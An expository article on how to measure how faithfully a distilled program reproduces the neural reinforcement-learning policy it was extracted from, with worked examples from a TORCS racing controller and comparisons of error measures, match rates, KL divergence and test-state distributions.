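# Measuring how faithfully a program reproduces the neural policy it was distilled from

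## Turning a neural policy into a program

In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions in an environment, usually a simulated one, and receives a numerical reward after each. A learning algorithm adjusts the software so that it collects more reward over time. In most current work the software is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large number of numerical weights. Such networks can drive simulated cars and play video games well, but a person who inspects the weights can rarely tell what the network will do next.

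In distillation, a search algorithm looks for a short program, such as a decision tree or a few control formulas, that picks much the same actions as the neural network. The network is called the teacher (many papers write "oracle" or "expert"). Fidelity is how closely the program's behaviour matches the teacher's, whether or not that behaviour is good.

### A simulated racing car

TORCS, The Open Racing Car Simulator, is an open-source driving game with a detailed physics engine, and researchers often use it to test controllers. In the competition version, described in *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013), the game sends the controller sensor readings every 20 milliseconds of simulated time. The controller sends back settings for the steering wheel, pedals and gearbox.

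The *state* is the environment's situation at one such step. For a car on a track, it includes the car's position and speed, the engine's speed, and the shape of the track ahead. A controller gets information about the state only through its sensors. The controllers in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) read 29 sensors and set two numbers, acceleration and steering.

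A *policy* is a rule that maps what the agent has observed to its next action. Many policies use only the latest observations. Others need the past, for instance to work out whether an engine is speeding up, so they take as input the *history*, which is the sequence of observations and actions from the start of the run up to the present step.

A *trajectory* is the record of states and actions over one whole run (also called an episode), here perhaps one lap. Each step earns a reward, and the *return* is the total over the run. TORCS has no reward of its own, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2018) points out, so experimenters have to write one. A typical formula, from *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* (2019), is

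$$r_t = V\cos\theta - V\sin\theta - V\,|\text{trackPos}|$$

where $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ the angle between the car and the track's axis, and trackPos the car's position relative to the centre line. Driving fast along the track pays, and driving fast far from the middle costs. Verma and colleagues also built their reward from speed, angle and position. Formally their return is $R(\pi) = \mathbf{E}[\sum_i \gamma^i R_i]$, the expected sum of the rewards $R_i$ under policy $\pi$, with a constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Their results tables give the average reward per time step instead.

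The last term is the *visited-state distribution*, which is how often each state occurs when a given policy is in control. It depends on both the policy and the environment. For example, a competent driver's laps consist almost entirely of states where the car is on the road and pointing the right way. If a program driving the same track misjudges one bend, its run will include states where the car faces a wall, which may never occur in the competent driver's laps.

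### Train, record, search

Distillation has three steps. The first is to train the teacher by ordinary reinforcement learning, without trying to make it readable. Verma and colleagues' teacher had three 600-node layers and some smaller ones.

The teacher then drives a lap, and the experimenters record the sensor readings and the action it chose at every step. Johansson, König and Niklasson, in *The Truth is in There*, describe this as treating the network as an oracle. The method uses only the network's inputs and outputs, not its weights, so it also works on other kinds of models.

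The third step is to search for a program whose outputs are close to the recorded ones. The programming language has to be narrow, because the space of all possible programs is far too large to search. Verma and colleagues narrowed it with what they call a sketch, a grammar that fixes a program's general shape but leaves the details open. Their sketch allows nested if-then-else conditions on the sensor readings, with a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller at the end of each branch. A PID controller is a standard engineering formula for holding a reading at a target. It adds three terms, based on the present error, the sum of recent errors and how fast the reading is changing.

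The algorithm lists program templates with the numbers left blank, shorter ones first, then tunes the numbers to minimise the summed output distance, the total gap between the program's and the teacher's outputs over the stored histories. The new program then drives a lap, and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken at each set of readings. The algorithm adds these pairs to the data, as in dataset aggregation (DAgger), and repeats the process until the program's reward stops improving.

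Removing either the sketch or the teacher made the results worse. Without the sketch, twelve hours of search found no program that could complete a lap on either of two tracks. Without the teacher, the algorithm had to search on reward alone. On the easier track, CG-Speedway-1, it found a program that took 2 minutes 7 seconds a lap, compared with just under 1 minute 2 seconds for the full method's program. On the harder track, Aalborg, it ran out of time.

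The same outline works for other kinds of program. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) used it to distill ready-made teachers into roughly 40,000 small policies, including decision trees, linear formulas and small networks. One of these policies, for a task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, computes three weighted sums of the car's position and velocity, one for each action, and chooses the action with the largest sum.

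### The acceleration program

Verma and colleagues obtained the following program for the accelerator by training on Aalborg. The layout here is slightly opened up.

```
if   (0.001 - peek(h_TrackPos, -1) > 0)
 and (0.001 + peek(h_TrackPos, -1) > 0)

then  3.97 * peek((0.44 - h_RPM), -1)
    + 0.01 * fold(+, (0.44 - h_RPM))
    + 48.79 * (peek(h_RPM, -2) - peek(h_RPM, -1))

else  3.97 * peek((0.40 - h_RPM), -1)
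    + 0.01 * fold(+, (0.40 - h_RPM))
    + 48.79 * (peek(h_RPM, -2) - peek(h_RPM, -1))
```

`h_TrackPos` and `h_RPM` are the histories of the track position and engine speed sensors. `peek(h, -1)` returns the latest reading and `peek(h, -2)` the one before it. `fold(+, ...)` adds up a sequence, in practice the five latest values.

The `if` condition tests track position. The sensor reads 0 on the centre line and passes 1 or −1 when the car leaves the track, so both inequalities hold only when the reading is within 0.001 of 0. On a track ten metres wide, this is a strip about one centimetre across. Unless the steering keeps the car almost exactly on the centre line, the `else` branch must run for most of a lap, and a comparison with the teacher on states outside the strip would never test the `then` branch.

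Inside the strip, the program steers engine speed towards a target of 0.44, on a scale that Verma and colleagues take to run from 0 to 1. The 3.97 line adds more the further engine speed is below target. The 0.01 line adds a little if the speed has been below target for several steps. The 48.79 line subtracts when engine speed is rising and adds when it is falling, which damps sudden changes.

If the engine reading stays at 0.30 for five steps, the output is 3.97 × 0.14 plus 0.01 × 0.70, or about 0.56. If the latest reading were 0.31 instead, the damping term would subtract 0.49 and the output would be about 0.04.

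Outside the strip, only the target changes, to 0.40. A steady input of 0.30 then gives an output of about 0.40, and the outputs of the two branches differ by 0.16 for every history. In driving terms, the program keeps the engine turning at a moderate speed, slightly higher when the car is dead centre, and eases off sharply if the engine starts to race.

The program does not use the other 27 sensors. It has no input for the shape of the road ahead, so if the teacher slows down before a bend, the program cannot copy it until the bend affects the car's position or engine speed. A separate one-line PID formula controls steering, with a track-position target of 0.

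### What people want such programs for

The obvious use of such a program is to read it. A person can work through the program above on paper and change it. The tree programs in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) were meant for explanation and editing by hand. Kohler and colleagues also list detecting misalignment, where a policy has learned to pursue something other than what its designers intended.

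Short programs are also easier to prove things about. Verma and colleagues proved that if engine speed has changed by less than 0.006 in total over the last few readings, the acceleration program's output changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. They did not expect to prove anything comparable about the teacher in reasonable time, because Reluplex, the network verifier they cite, had handled networks at most 300 nodes wide.

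Another reason to distill a large network is that it may be too slow or too big for the hardware that has to run it, as Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) note in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*. On the hill-climbing task, their teacher network had 1,419 trainable parameters, and their best "soft" decision tree (one whose branches are probabilities) had 190. The deepest soft trees, however, had more parameters than the teacher.

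Some of these uses need more fidelity than others. If the program replaces the network in the car, a proof about the program applies directly to the controller driving the car. If the network stays in the car and the program only explains it, the explanation and the proof apply to the network only to the extent that the program matches it.

### Four properties of an extracted program

Extracting rules from networks is older than deep reinforcement learning, and so is the standard list of what to check. The list goes back to *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995), which was written for classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories. The middle column below gives the usual definitions, from *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004), and the right-hand column applies them to the racing car.

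| Property | For rules taken from a classifier | For the racing program |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of test examples that the rules classify correctly | No answer key exists, so return or lap time stands in |
| Fidelity | Share of test examples on which rules and network agree | Closeness of the program's actions to the teacher's |
| Consistency | Whether rules extracted under different training sessions classify the test examples alike | Whether a retrained teacher yields a program that drives the same way |
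| Comprehensibility | Number of rules, and of conditions per rule | Length and number of branches |

*Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) still uses the same four criteria. The comprehensibility criterion has drawn objections. Kohler and colleagues point out that a single decision uses only one path through a tree, so they measure the time to compute one action as well as the size of the whole program.

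Accuracy and fidelity are easy to run together. Zhou writes them as

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \text{Prob}[f_R(x) \neq h(x)], \qquad \text{fidelity} = 1 - \text{Prob}[f_R(x) \neq f_N(x)]$$

where $f_R$ is the function that the rules compute, $f_N$ the network's function and $h$ the right answer. Only the standard of comparison differs. Whenever the network is wrong about some $x$, the rules cannot satisfy both, and which to prefer is a matter of dispute.

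With policies, fidelity and performance can diverge much more, because many ways of driving a lap earn about the same reward. On CG-Speedway-1, Verma and colleagues measured an average reward of 115.32 for the program and 118.39 for the teacher, a difference of under 3 per cent. Yet the teacher's steering varied far more, with a standard deviation of 0.60 against the program's 0.13. Each figure comes from that driver's own race, so the comparison shows that they drove differently overall, but not how often they would act differently in the same state. A faithful program can also drive badly if its teacher does, and even with a good teacher a few mismatches may be enough to ruin the run. The teacher's lap of Aalborg took 1 minute 50 seconds, which at one decision every 20 milliseconds is about 5,500 decisions. A program could agree with the teacher on 99 per cent of them and still choose wrongly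 for a full second on the way into one bend.

Zhou's formula for fidelity also requires a fixed set of test examples and a yes-or-no criterion for whether two outputs agree, and a policy comes with neither. The choice of measure can even reverse a ranking, as Dahlin and colleagues found when they compared ordinary decision trees of increasing depth with their hill-climbing teacher. On a fixed grid of states, deeper trees chose the teacher's action more often. But when tree and teacher each ran from the same 400 starting states, the gap between their returns grew slightly with depth. So a claim that a program is faithful to its teacher is incomplete unless it specifies the inputs, the distance measure, and whose actions controlled the run.

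## Measuring agreement on a single decision

Suppose an experimenter has a set $\mathcal{H}$ of histories (collecting it is a separate problem) and knows the teacher's output on each. Running the program on the same histories gives a second list of outputs. Several formulas reduce the two lists to one number, and the choice of formula can change which of two programs scores as closer to the teacher.

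### Distances between outputs

The summed output distance that Verma and colleagues minimised is

$$d(e_N, e) = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \lVert e(h) - e_N(h) \rVert$$

where $e_N(h)$ is the teacher's output on history $h$ and $e(h)$ is the program's. The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the length of a vector. In their experiments it is the Euclidean length: square the difference in each output, add the squares and take the root. With a single output, such as steering, this is just the absolute difference.

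Three other measures use the same differences. With $n$ histories in the set, they are

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{h} \lVert e(h) - e_N(h) \rVert, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{h} \lVert e(h) - e_N(h) \rVert^2, \qquad \text{max} = \max_{h} \lVert e(h) - e_N(h) \rVert$$

One error of 0.5 adds as much to the mean error as ten errors of 0.05 combined, but ten times as much to the mean squared error (MSE). The maximum error depends only on the worst history. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives MSE as a simple choice when teacher and student both output one definite number.

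The last of the numerical measures, R², compares the squared error with the spread of the teacher's own outputs:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{h} (e(h) - e_N(h))^2}{\sum_{h} (e_N(h) - \bar{e}_N)^2}$$

Here $\bar{e}_N$ is the teacher's average output over the set. A perfect program scores 1. A program that outputs the teacher's average for every input scores 0, and a worse program scores below 0.

### Two programs with the same summed distance

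For example, the teacher and two programs steer as follows on five histories from a drive. Program B always outputs the teacher's steering value plus 0.116.

| History | Teacher | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.216 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.116 |
| 3 | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.084 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.166 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.716 |

Program A is nearly right four times and badly wrong once, when the teacher turns hard and A barely turns. Program B always steers slightly too far to one side. To compare actions as well as numbers, we count outputs above 0.08 as left, outputs below −0.08 as right, and the rest as straight.

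| Measure | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Summed distance | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Mean distance | 0.116 | 0.116 |
| Mean squared error | 0.051 | 0.013 |
| Maximum error | 0.50 | 0.116 |
| R² | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Matching actions | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

A and B tie on summed distance. B is more faithful by squared error, maximum error and R², while A is more faithful by matching actions, where it gets a perfect score despite missing the sharp turn. Both rankings are right, for different purposes. Maximum error is the measure to use for checking whether the program ever departs far from what the teacher would do, and A fails that check. For predicting which way the car will turn, A is the better program.

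R² also depends heavily on which histories are in the set. Without the fifth history, A's R² rises from 0.28 to 0.94 and B's falls from 0.81 to −0.04, although B's error on each remaining history is unchanged. The sharp turn in that history supplied most of the spread in the teacher's outputs, and B's constant offset of 0.116 is large relative to the spread that remains. An R² is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the spread of the teacher's outputs. The squared correlation coefficient is also often written R², and B scores a perfect 1 on that measure because adding a constant does not affect correlation.

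### Units, limits and labels

A summed distance grows with the number of histories. This doesn't matter within one round of Verma and colleagues' search, where every candidate program is scored on the same histories, but sums from different rounds can't be compared directly because the algorithm keeps adding histories. A program with B's constant offset would have a summed distance of about 640 over the roughly 5,500 decisions in the teacher's lap of Aalborg. Adding the histories from the distilled program's own lap, which took 2 minutes 39 seconds, would raise the total above 1,500, though the program would be no less faithful. Dividing the sum by $n$ removes this dependence on the number of histories.

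When a policy has several outputs, the combined error depends on their units. Suppose steering runs from −1 to 1 and the accelerator pedal is recorded as a percentage. Then A's steering error of 0.50 on the sharp turn counts the same as a pedal error of half a percentage point. Dividing each output's error by that output's permitted range is one way to fix this. Dividing by the teacher's standard deviation is another, but it makes the score depend on the track. The standard deviation of the teacher's steering was 0.90 on Aalborg, 1.5 times that on CG-Speedway-1, so the same steering error would count for a third less on Aalborg.

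Raw outputs can also differ when the executed actions are the same. TORCS clips every action to a fixed range, and the acceleration program's output can fall well outside that range. If engine speed drops from a steady 0.34 to 0.30 in one step while the car is off the centre line, the program outputs about 2.35. If the upper limit is 1, a teacher output of 1 has the same effect on the car, though the raw outputs differ by about 1.35. It is safer to clip both outputs before comparing them.

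When actions are discrete, their numbers may be only labels. Verma and colleagues applied the Euclidean distance to simple control games with actions numbered 0, 1 and 2, so choosing 2 when the teacher chose 0 counted as twice the error of choosing 1. That may be tolerable for a game where the numbers happen to run from one direction to the other, but it makes no sense in general. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a network that chooses among 219 ways of reconnecting a simulated power grid. The two actions it chooses most often are numbers 147 and 67, and the difference of 80 doesn't measure how much the actions differ.

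### Counting matching actions

For labels, the natural measure is the action-match rate, which is Zhou's fidelity for classifiers applied to histories:

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbf{1}[e(h) = e_N(h)]$$

where the bracket is 1 if program and teacher choose the same action and 0 if they do not. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) defines fidelity by this formula and computes it on 20,000 examples that the tree-fitting algorithm had not used.

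A large mismatch lowers the match rate no more than a small one. Matching continuous outputs also requires dividing them into categories, and the choice of boundaries can determine the result. With boundaries of ±0.30 instead of ±0.08 in the steering example, the teacher goes straight four times and left once. B then matches 5 of 5 decisions and A matches 4, which reverses their ranking. A program that always goes straight would also match 4 of 5.

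Agreement can also be measured without categories, by counting a match whenever the two outputs differ by no more than some tolerance. Verma and colleagues used such a condition in a second version of their search, which was based on a constraint solver and which they could run only on the control games. Like a category boundary, a tolerance is a cutoff, and a small change in it can change the result. B matches on all five histories at a tolerance of 0.12 but on none at 0.11.

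Near-ties cause the same trouble for networks that choose among discrete actions. These networks usually score each action and take the highest. Suppose the teacher scores two actions at 10.10 and 10.00, and a copy scores them at 10.04 and 10.06. The copy is off by only 0.06 on each, but it picks the other action. This counts as a full mismatch even if the two actions are about equally good, so some loss functions weight each mismatch by how much it reduces the return. For exact ties, *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) puts the actions in a fixed order and takes the first one with the top score. Without such a rule, "the teacher's action" is not well defined, and the match rate depends on how the software breaks ties.

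A looser variant counts a match if the program's action is among the teacher's $k$ most probable ones. Dmitruka and Freivalds' decision tree matched the teacher's first choice in 78.3 per cent of test states, and one of its top three in 99.9 per cent. The tree's mistakes may nearly all have been near-ties, but the top-three rate can't confirm this, because it would also count a second choice to which the teacher gave a probability of only 1 per cent.

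### The constant program as a baseline

A high match rate is easy to get when the teacher nearly always takes the same action. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) reports an extreme case from Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game with nine actions. It distilled teacher networks trained with three different algorithms, and one of these teachers took the same action throughout its recorded runs. A program that always chose that action would match this teacher on every recorded state, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it.

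One response is to leave such teachers out. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026), which distils networks that control simulated creatures, discards any network that chose the same action on at least 90 per cent of random inputs. A simpler precaution is to report the best constant program's match rate next to the distilled program's.

Dmitruka and Freivalds report no such baseline, and in their case it probably matters. In their picture of the tree's top three levels, one leaf covers 89.6 per cent of the samples and predicts action 147. The full tree is 18 levels deep and may split that leaf further. If it does not, and if the test states are distributed like the samples, the tree chooses action 147 in at least 89.6 per cent of test states. The tree is wrong in 21.7 per cent of test states overall, so even if every mistake fell in that leaf, action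 147 would be the teacher's first choice in at least about 68 per cent. A program that always chose action 147 would therefore match the teacher at least that often, and the tree's 78.3 per cent would be a modest gain over it.

Their random forest, a combination of 100 trees fitted to the same data, matched the teacher's first choice only 63.3 per cent of the time, below this estimate for the constant program. The forest and the single tree both kept the grid running for an average of 4,728 steps across 100 test episodes, even though their match rates differed by 15 percentage points.

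Cohen's kappa builds a baseline into the score:

$$\kappa = \frac{m - m_c}{1 - m_c}$$

Here $m_c$ is the expected match rate if the program and teacher chose actions independently, each with its usual frequencies. In the steering example, with boundaries at ±0.08, A has a kappa of 1 and B has a kappa of 0.375. A program that always chooses the same action has a kappa of 0. Balanced accuracy serves a similar purpose by averaging the match rates for each of the teacher's actions. If a teacher brakes in 1 per cent of histories, a program that never brakes has a match rate of 99 per cent, a kappa of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent.

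However, kappa does not make scores comparable across tasks. *Limits to classification performance by relating Kullback-Leibler divergence to Cohen's Kappa* (2024) points out that kappa's value depends on how unequal the frequencies are. The plain match rate, reported beside the constant program's rate, is easier to interpret.

### Teachers that choose at random

Many trained networks output a probability for each action and then sample an action from those probabilities. An evaluator has to decide whether to compare the program with the network's most probable action, the action it sampled, or the probabilities.

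Studies commonly compare the program's action with the teacher's most probable action, as Garrido-Merchán does. A program that matches this action in every state reproduces a deterministic version of the teacher, whereas the teacher itself samples its actions. The deterministic version may earn a higher or lower return, because the action a network chooses most often is not always the best one. Garrido-Merchán therefore computes the difference in return between the two versions separately.

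Scoring a program against recorded actions sampled from the teacher limits how high the score can be. Suppose the teacher goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. A program that always goes left will match a sampled action 70 per cent of the time, and no program can do better. The teacher itself would score lower, because a second sample matches the first with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

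Niu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Staged Semantic Distillation*, turned this self-agreement into a yardstick. Leaving out a correction they make for unequal action frequencies, their ratio is

$$R = \frac{\mathbf{E}_h[\,p(e(h) \mid h)\,]}{\mathbf{E}_h[\,\sum_a p(a \mid h)^2\,]}$$

where $p(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the teacher takes action $a$ on history $h$, and $\mathbf{E}_h$ is the average over histories. The numerator is how often the student matches a draw, and the denominator is how often the teacher would match itself. Their teacher is a language model that plays traders in a simulated market. The student is a small neural network and not a readable program, but the arithmetic is the same for either. They reran the teacher about 20 times on each of 1,998 buy-or-sell decisions. With the teacher's written analysis of the day held fixed, its balanced accuracy against its own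 recorded decisions was 0.937. The student's was 0.910, so $R$ was 97.1 per cent.

That figure needs careful interpretation. Niu and colleagues point out that a constant predictor would reach 53.4 per cent on the same scale, and that $R$ can exceed 100 per cent. In the left-right example, the program that always goes left has an $R$ of 0.70/0.58, or 121 per cent.

The third option is to compare probabilities. If the program also has a distribution over actions, $q(a \mid h)$, the total variation distance on one history is half the sum of the absolute differences between $p$ and $q$. More papers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions:

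$$D(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_a p(a \mid h)\log\frac{p(a \mid h)}{q(a \mid h)}, \qquad D(q \,\Vert\, p) = \sum_a q(a \mid h)\log\frac{q(a \mid h)}{p(a \mid h)}$$

Forward KL (left) is large when the program rarely does something the teacher often does, and reverse KL (right) is large when the program often does something the teacher rarely does. Suppose a teacher facing an obstacle goes left with probability 0.49, right with 0.49 and straight on with 0.02. One program chooses each action a third of the time. Another goes left with probability 0.98 and takes each of the other actions with probability 0.01. Forward KL is much lower for the first program (0.32 against 1.58), even though it hits the obstacle a third of the time. Reverse KL is slightly lower for the second (0.63 against 0.68). *Internalize the Temperature* (2026), which deals with language models, reports no consensus on which direction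 is preferable.

Most distilled programs are deterministic, which makes forward KL useless because it is infinite whenever the teacher assigns any probability to an action the program does not take. Total variation still works, and equals $1 - p(e(h) \mid h)$, the probability that an action sampled from the teacher differs from the program's action.

Some teachers don't output action probabilities. A Q-network, for example, outputs a Q-value for each action, which is the expected return from taking that action and then following the teacher. Researchers convert Q-values into probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. A lower temperature puts more of the probability on the action with the highest Q-value. In the earlier near-tie, the teacher's Q-values were 10.10 and 10.00, and the copy's were 10.04 and 10.06. At a temperature of 1, both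 distributions are close to even and the forward KL is 0.002. At 0.01, the teacher's distribution puts almost all the probability on the first action, the copy's puts most of it on the second, and the KL is 2.1. A KL score computed from Q-values therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the temperature.

Low temperatures seem to work better, at least for training. *Policy Distillation* (2015) found 0.01 best for students of Atari-playing Q-networks. In the same experiments, students trained on the squared error between Q-values played worse than students trained with KL, even though training reduced that error. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) explains that sharpening with a low temperature accentuates the differences between actions, which determine the teacher's choice.

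### Continuous actions in two recent studies

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026) studies balancing a pole on a moving cart. The teacher can output any torque between −3 and 3. The student is a decision tree of depth 7, so it has at most 128 leaves, each of which outputs one fixed torque. Even if those torques were spread evenly over the range, they would be about 0.047 apart, so some error is unavoidable.

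They scored the tree on recorded states by MSE and R². They report a strong correlation and show it in a plot of the tree's torques against the teacher's, but they give no value for either measure. When the tree ran by itself, it kept the pole up for 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes. It also switched the direction of the force rapidly back and forth, which they warn could wear out real hardware. MSE and R² barely reflect this switching, because neither depends on the order of the errors, and because torques near the balance point can be so small that a push in the wrong direction adds almost nothing to the squared error. They sensibly list the rate of sign changes as a separate measure. Their account of the pole's motion needs correcting, because they say it swings between about ±0.5 radians while staying inside a failure limit of 0.2095.

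Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distilled a controller that divides a 5G cell's radio capacity among three classes of traffic. The teacher has a probability distribution for each share, with a mean and a variance. They kept only the mean, and searched for a separate formula for each share, ranking candidates by

$$J = \frac{1}{1 + \text{MSE}}$$

Keeping only the mean is reasonable if the program will replace the teacher, since operators do not want random allocations. But $J$ is then the same whether the teacher's share varied little or widely. If that share has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its expected squared distance from the program's output is $(e(h) - \mu)^2 + \sigma^2$, and $J$ omits the second term.

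$J$ is also misleadingly high when outputs are small. In the steering example it is 0.95 for A and 0.99 for B, but a program that always outputs the teacher's average of 0.11 gets 0.93. This does not matter for ranking formulas, as Lu and colleagues do, but $J$ would be a poor measure of fidelity to publish.

In their headline results, the distilled programs earned 78 per cent of the teacher's reward on dividing capacity and 87 per cent on deciding when a phone should switch to another cell. Those figures include a safety layer that corrects the program's output before the network acts on it. With the layer switched off, the first figure fell to 62 per cent. The 78 per cent therefore measures how well the corrected program performs, not how closely the formulas follow the teacher.

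### Comparing on histories

All the formulas above take a history $h$ as input, which a program with memory needs. With the car exactly on the centre line, the acceleration program from TORCS outputs about 0.04 when the latest engine-speed reading is 0.31 and the four before it were 0.30. If all five were 0.31, it would output about 0.52. A file that pairs single states with the teacher's actions lacks the earlier readings needed to run this program. Filling them in with copies of the latest one would give 0.52 whatever the earlier readings were, so the damping term would never be tested.

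Histories also contain past outputs, and a student's score can depend on whether it or the teacher wrote them. Niu and colleagues' student had a balanced accuracy of 0.91 when its input included the analysis that the teacher had written that day, but 0.73 when it had to write its own analysis first. Part of that drop comes from the teacher, whose agreement with itself falls from 0.94 to 0.79 when it has to write a fresh analysis. Relative to the teacher's self-agreement, the student's score still fell from 97.1 to 92.3 per cent. A program that will run on its own needs to be tested on histories that contain its own earlier outputs.

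## Choosing the states on which to compare

A match rate on recorded laps is an average, so it depends on which states the recording contains. Writing the score as an expected value makes this explicit:

$$F(\mu) = \mathbf{E}_{s \sim \mu}\big[\,\mathbf{1}[e(s) = e_N(s)]\,\big]$$

Here $\mu$ is a probability distribution over states, and $s \sim \mu$ means the evaluator draws the test state $s$ from $\mu$. The inner bracket is the same test as in the action-match rate, but any other measure of agreement on a single decision can replace it. For a program with memory, the evaluator draws a history instead of a state.

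Suppose a racing program chooses the teacher's action in 99 per cent of states near the middle of the track but only 40 per cent near the edge. The teacher rarely goes near the edge, but the program often does. The program's agreement score then depends heavily on where the test states come from.

| Test states | Question the score answers | Share near the edge | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's laps | While the teacher drives, how often does the program predict its action? | 1% | 98.4% |
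| Program's laps | While the program drives, how often does it act as the teacher would? | 20% | 87.2% |
| Half from each | How well do they match over both drivers' laps? | 10.5% | 92.8% |
| Grid, or uniformly random inputs | Over how much of the chosen range do they agree? | 60% | 63.6% |

The score for the mixture is the average of the two drivers' scores. A reader can't recover those scores from 92.8 per cent alone, so it is better to report them separately.

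The evaluator estimates $F$ from a sample of $n$ states. If the draws are independent, the standard error is $\sqrt{F(1-F)/n}$, which is about 1 percentage point for a score of 95 per cent on 512 states. For the roughly 5,500 decisions in the teacher's lap of Aalborg, the same formula gives 0.3 points, but that is probably far too small. Successive states in a lap are 20 milliseconds apart and almost identical, so they carry much less information than 5,500 independent draws. Computing the match rate separately for each of several laps and measuring the spread gives a more realistic estimate of the error.

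### What each choice is good for

The teacher's states are the easiest to get because a recording of them already exists. They are also the right ones to use if the network will stay in control and the program will only explain it, because people will want explanations of what the network does in the states it reaches.

If the program will replace the network, the states the program visits matter more than those the network visits. To collect them, the evaluator lets the program act and runs the network on the same observations, without carrying out the network's actions. This requires a working copy of the network, not just a log of its behaviour.

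Comparing on the states each program reaches when it runs by itself gives every program a different test. A program that crashes after 200 decisions, having disagreed with the teacher twice, scores 99 per cent, while one that completes a lap of 5,500 decisions with 110 disagreements scores 98 per cent. The length of the run therefore has to appear next to the score.

A grid supplies states without running either policy. The evaluator divides the range of each state variable into steps and compares the two policies at every combination. This can reveal disagreements in states that neither policy has visited. But the evaluator has to choose the range, and every state in it counts equally, including states that the simulator can never produce. The number of states also grows exponentially with the number of variables, which soon makes a grid impossible to test. Two variables with 100 steps each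 give 10,000 states, but the 29 sensors of the TORCS controllers would give $10^{29}$ even with ten steps each.

Random inputs avoid this explosion because the evaluator can draw any number of them. But inputs drawn independently lose the relations between real ones, which matters most for programs that use histories. The acceleration program from TORCS multiplies the change between the last two engine-speed readings by 48.79. In a real lap those readings are close together. If they were independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the damping term would dominate the formula, and the output would fall between −1 and 1 only about 4 per cent of the time. A comparison on such histories would mostly test whether the teacher also produces extreme outputs in response to impossible jumps in engine speed.

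### Dataset aggregation

The same choice arises when fitting the program. Behavioural cloning uses only states that the teacher visited. If the fitted program makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, it reaches states for which the data contain no example. Dataset aggregation (DAgger) adds those states. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) gives a version for programs:

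1. Run the teacher for $N$ episodes and record each state with the teacher's action.
2. Search for a program that fits these pairs.
3. Run that program for $M$ episodes and record the states it reaches.
4. Compute the teacher's action in each of those states. The program's own actions determine which states come up, but they do not enter the data as answers.
5. Add the new pairs to the old ones and search again, starting from the current program.
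6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for a set number of rounds.

A cheaper variant of step 5 keeps the teacher's original pairs and the newest program's pairs, and discards those from earlier programs.

The two variants fit the program to different distributions of states. The paper's experiments used a pendulum that the controller must swing upright and balance, with $N = 5$, $M = 2$ and 200 steps an episode, so the teacher supplies 1,000 states and each program 400. If the algorithm keeps all the states, those visited by programs outnumber the teacher's from the third round on. In the less demanding variant, they stay at 29 per cent of the total.

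One of these experiments used a hand-written program as the teacher, and the search language could express that program, so a perfect match was possible. Ten rounds produced a program that could swing up the pendulum from any state, but it was not the same program as the teacher. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that some regions of the state space had few observations. In those regions the data hardly distinguish one program from another.

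With a neural network as teacher, four rounds were enough to produce a short formula that swung the pendulum up and balanced it. The program from round 56 resembled the network more closely, but it was 121 tokens long and earned only slightly more reward.

Labelling unfamiliar states also has a drawback. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* points out that a teacher that is not optimal everywhere may make mistakes in states it rarely visits. For example, a network that has hardly ever faced a wall during training may not act sensibly when it does. Fidelity is still measurable in such states, but a mismatch is weaker evidence that the program is at fault.

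The TORCS search by Verma and colleagues follows much the same steps, with a lap as the episode and $N = M = 1$. Standard dataset aggregation is meant to match the teacher as closely as possible, but Verma and colleagues used the match only to guide the search and judged the resulting programs by reward.

Pooling both drivers' laps gives more weight to the slower driver, because a slow lap contains more decisions. On Aalborg, the final program's lap lasted about 7,900 decisions and would make up 59 per cent of the histories if pooled with the teacher's one lap.

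### TORCS without the added laps

To test whether the added laps mattered, Verma and colleagues also ran the search on the teacher's lap alone. In twelve hours it found no program that could complete a lap on either track. They attribute this failure to a lack of information about the right action once the program strays even slightly from the teacher's path.

This is good evidence that the teacher's lap was not enough to fit a working program, and the explanation is plausible. But the results include only lap times and rewards, not how closely the failed programs matched the teacher on the lap they were fitted to. A close match would clearly show that a program can be faithful on the teacher's states and still be useless at driving, whereas a poor match would mean the search may have failed for some other reason.

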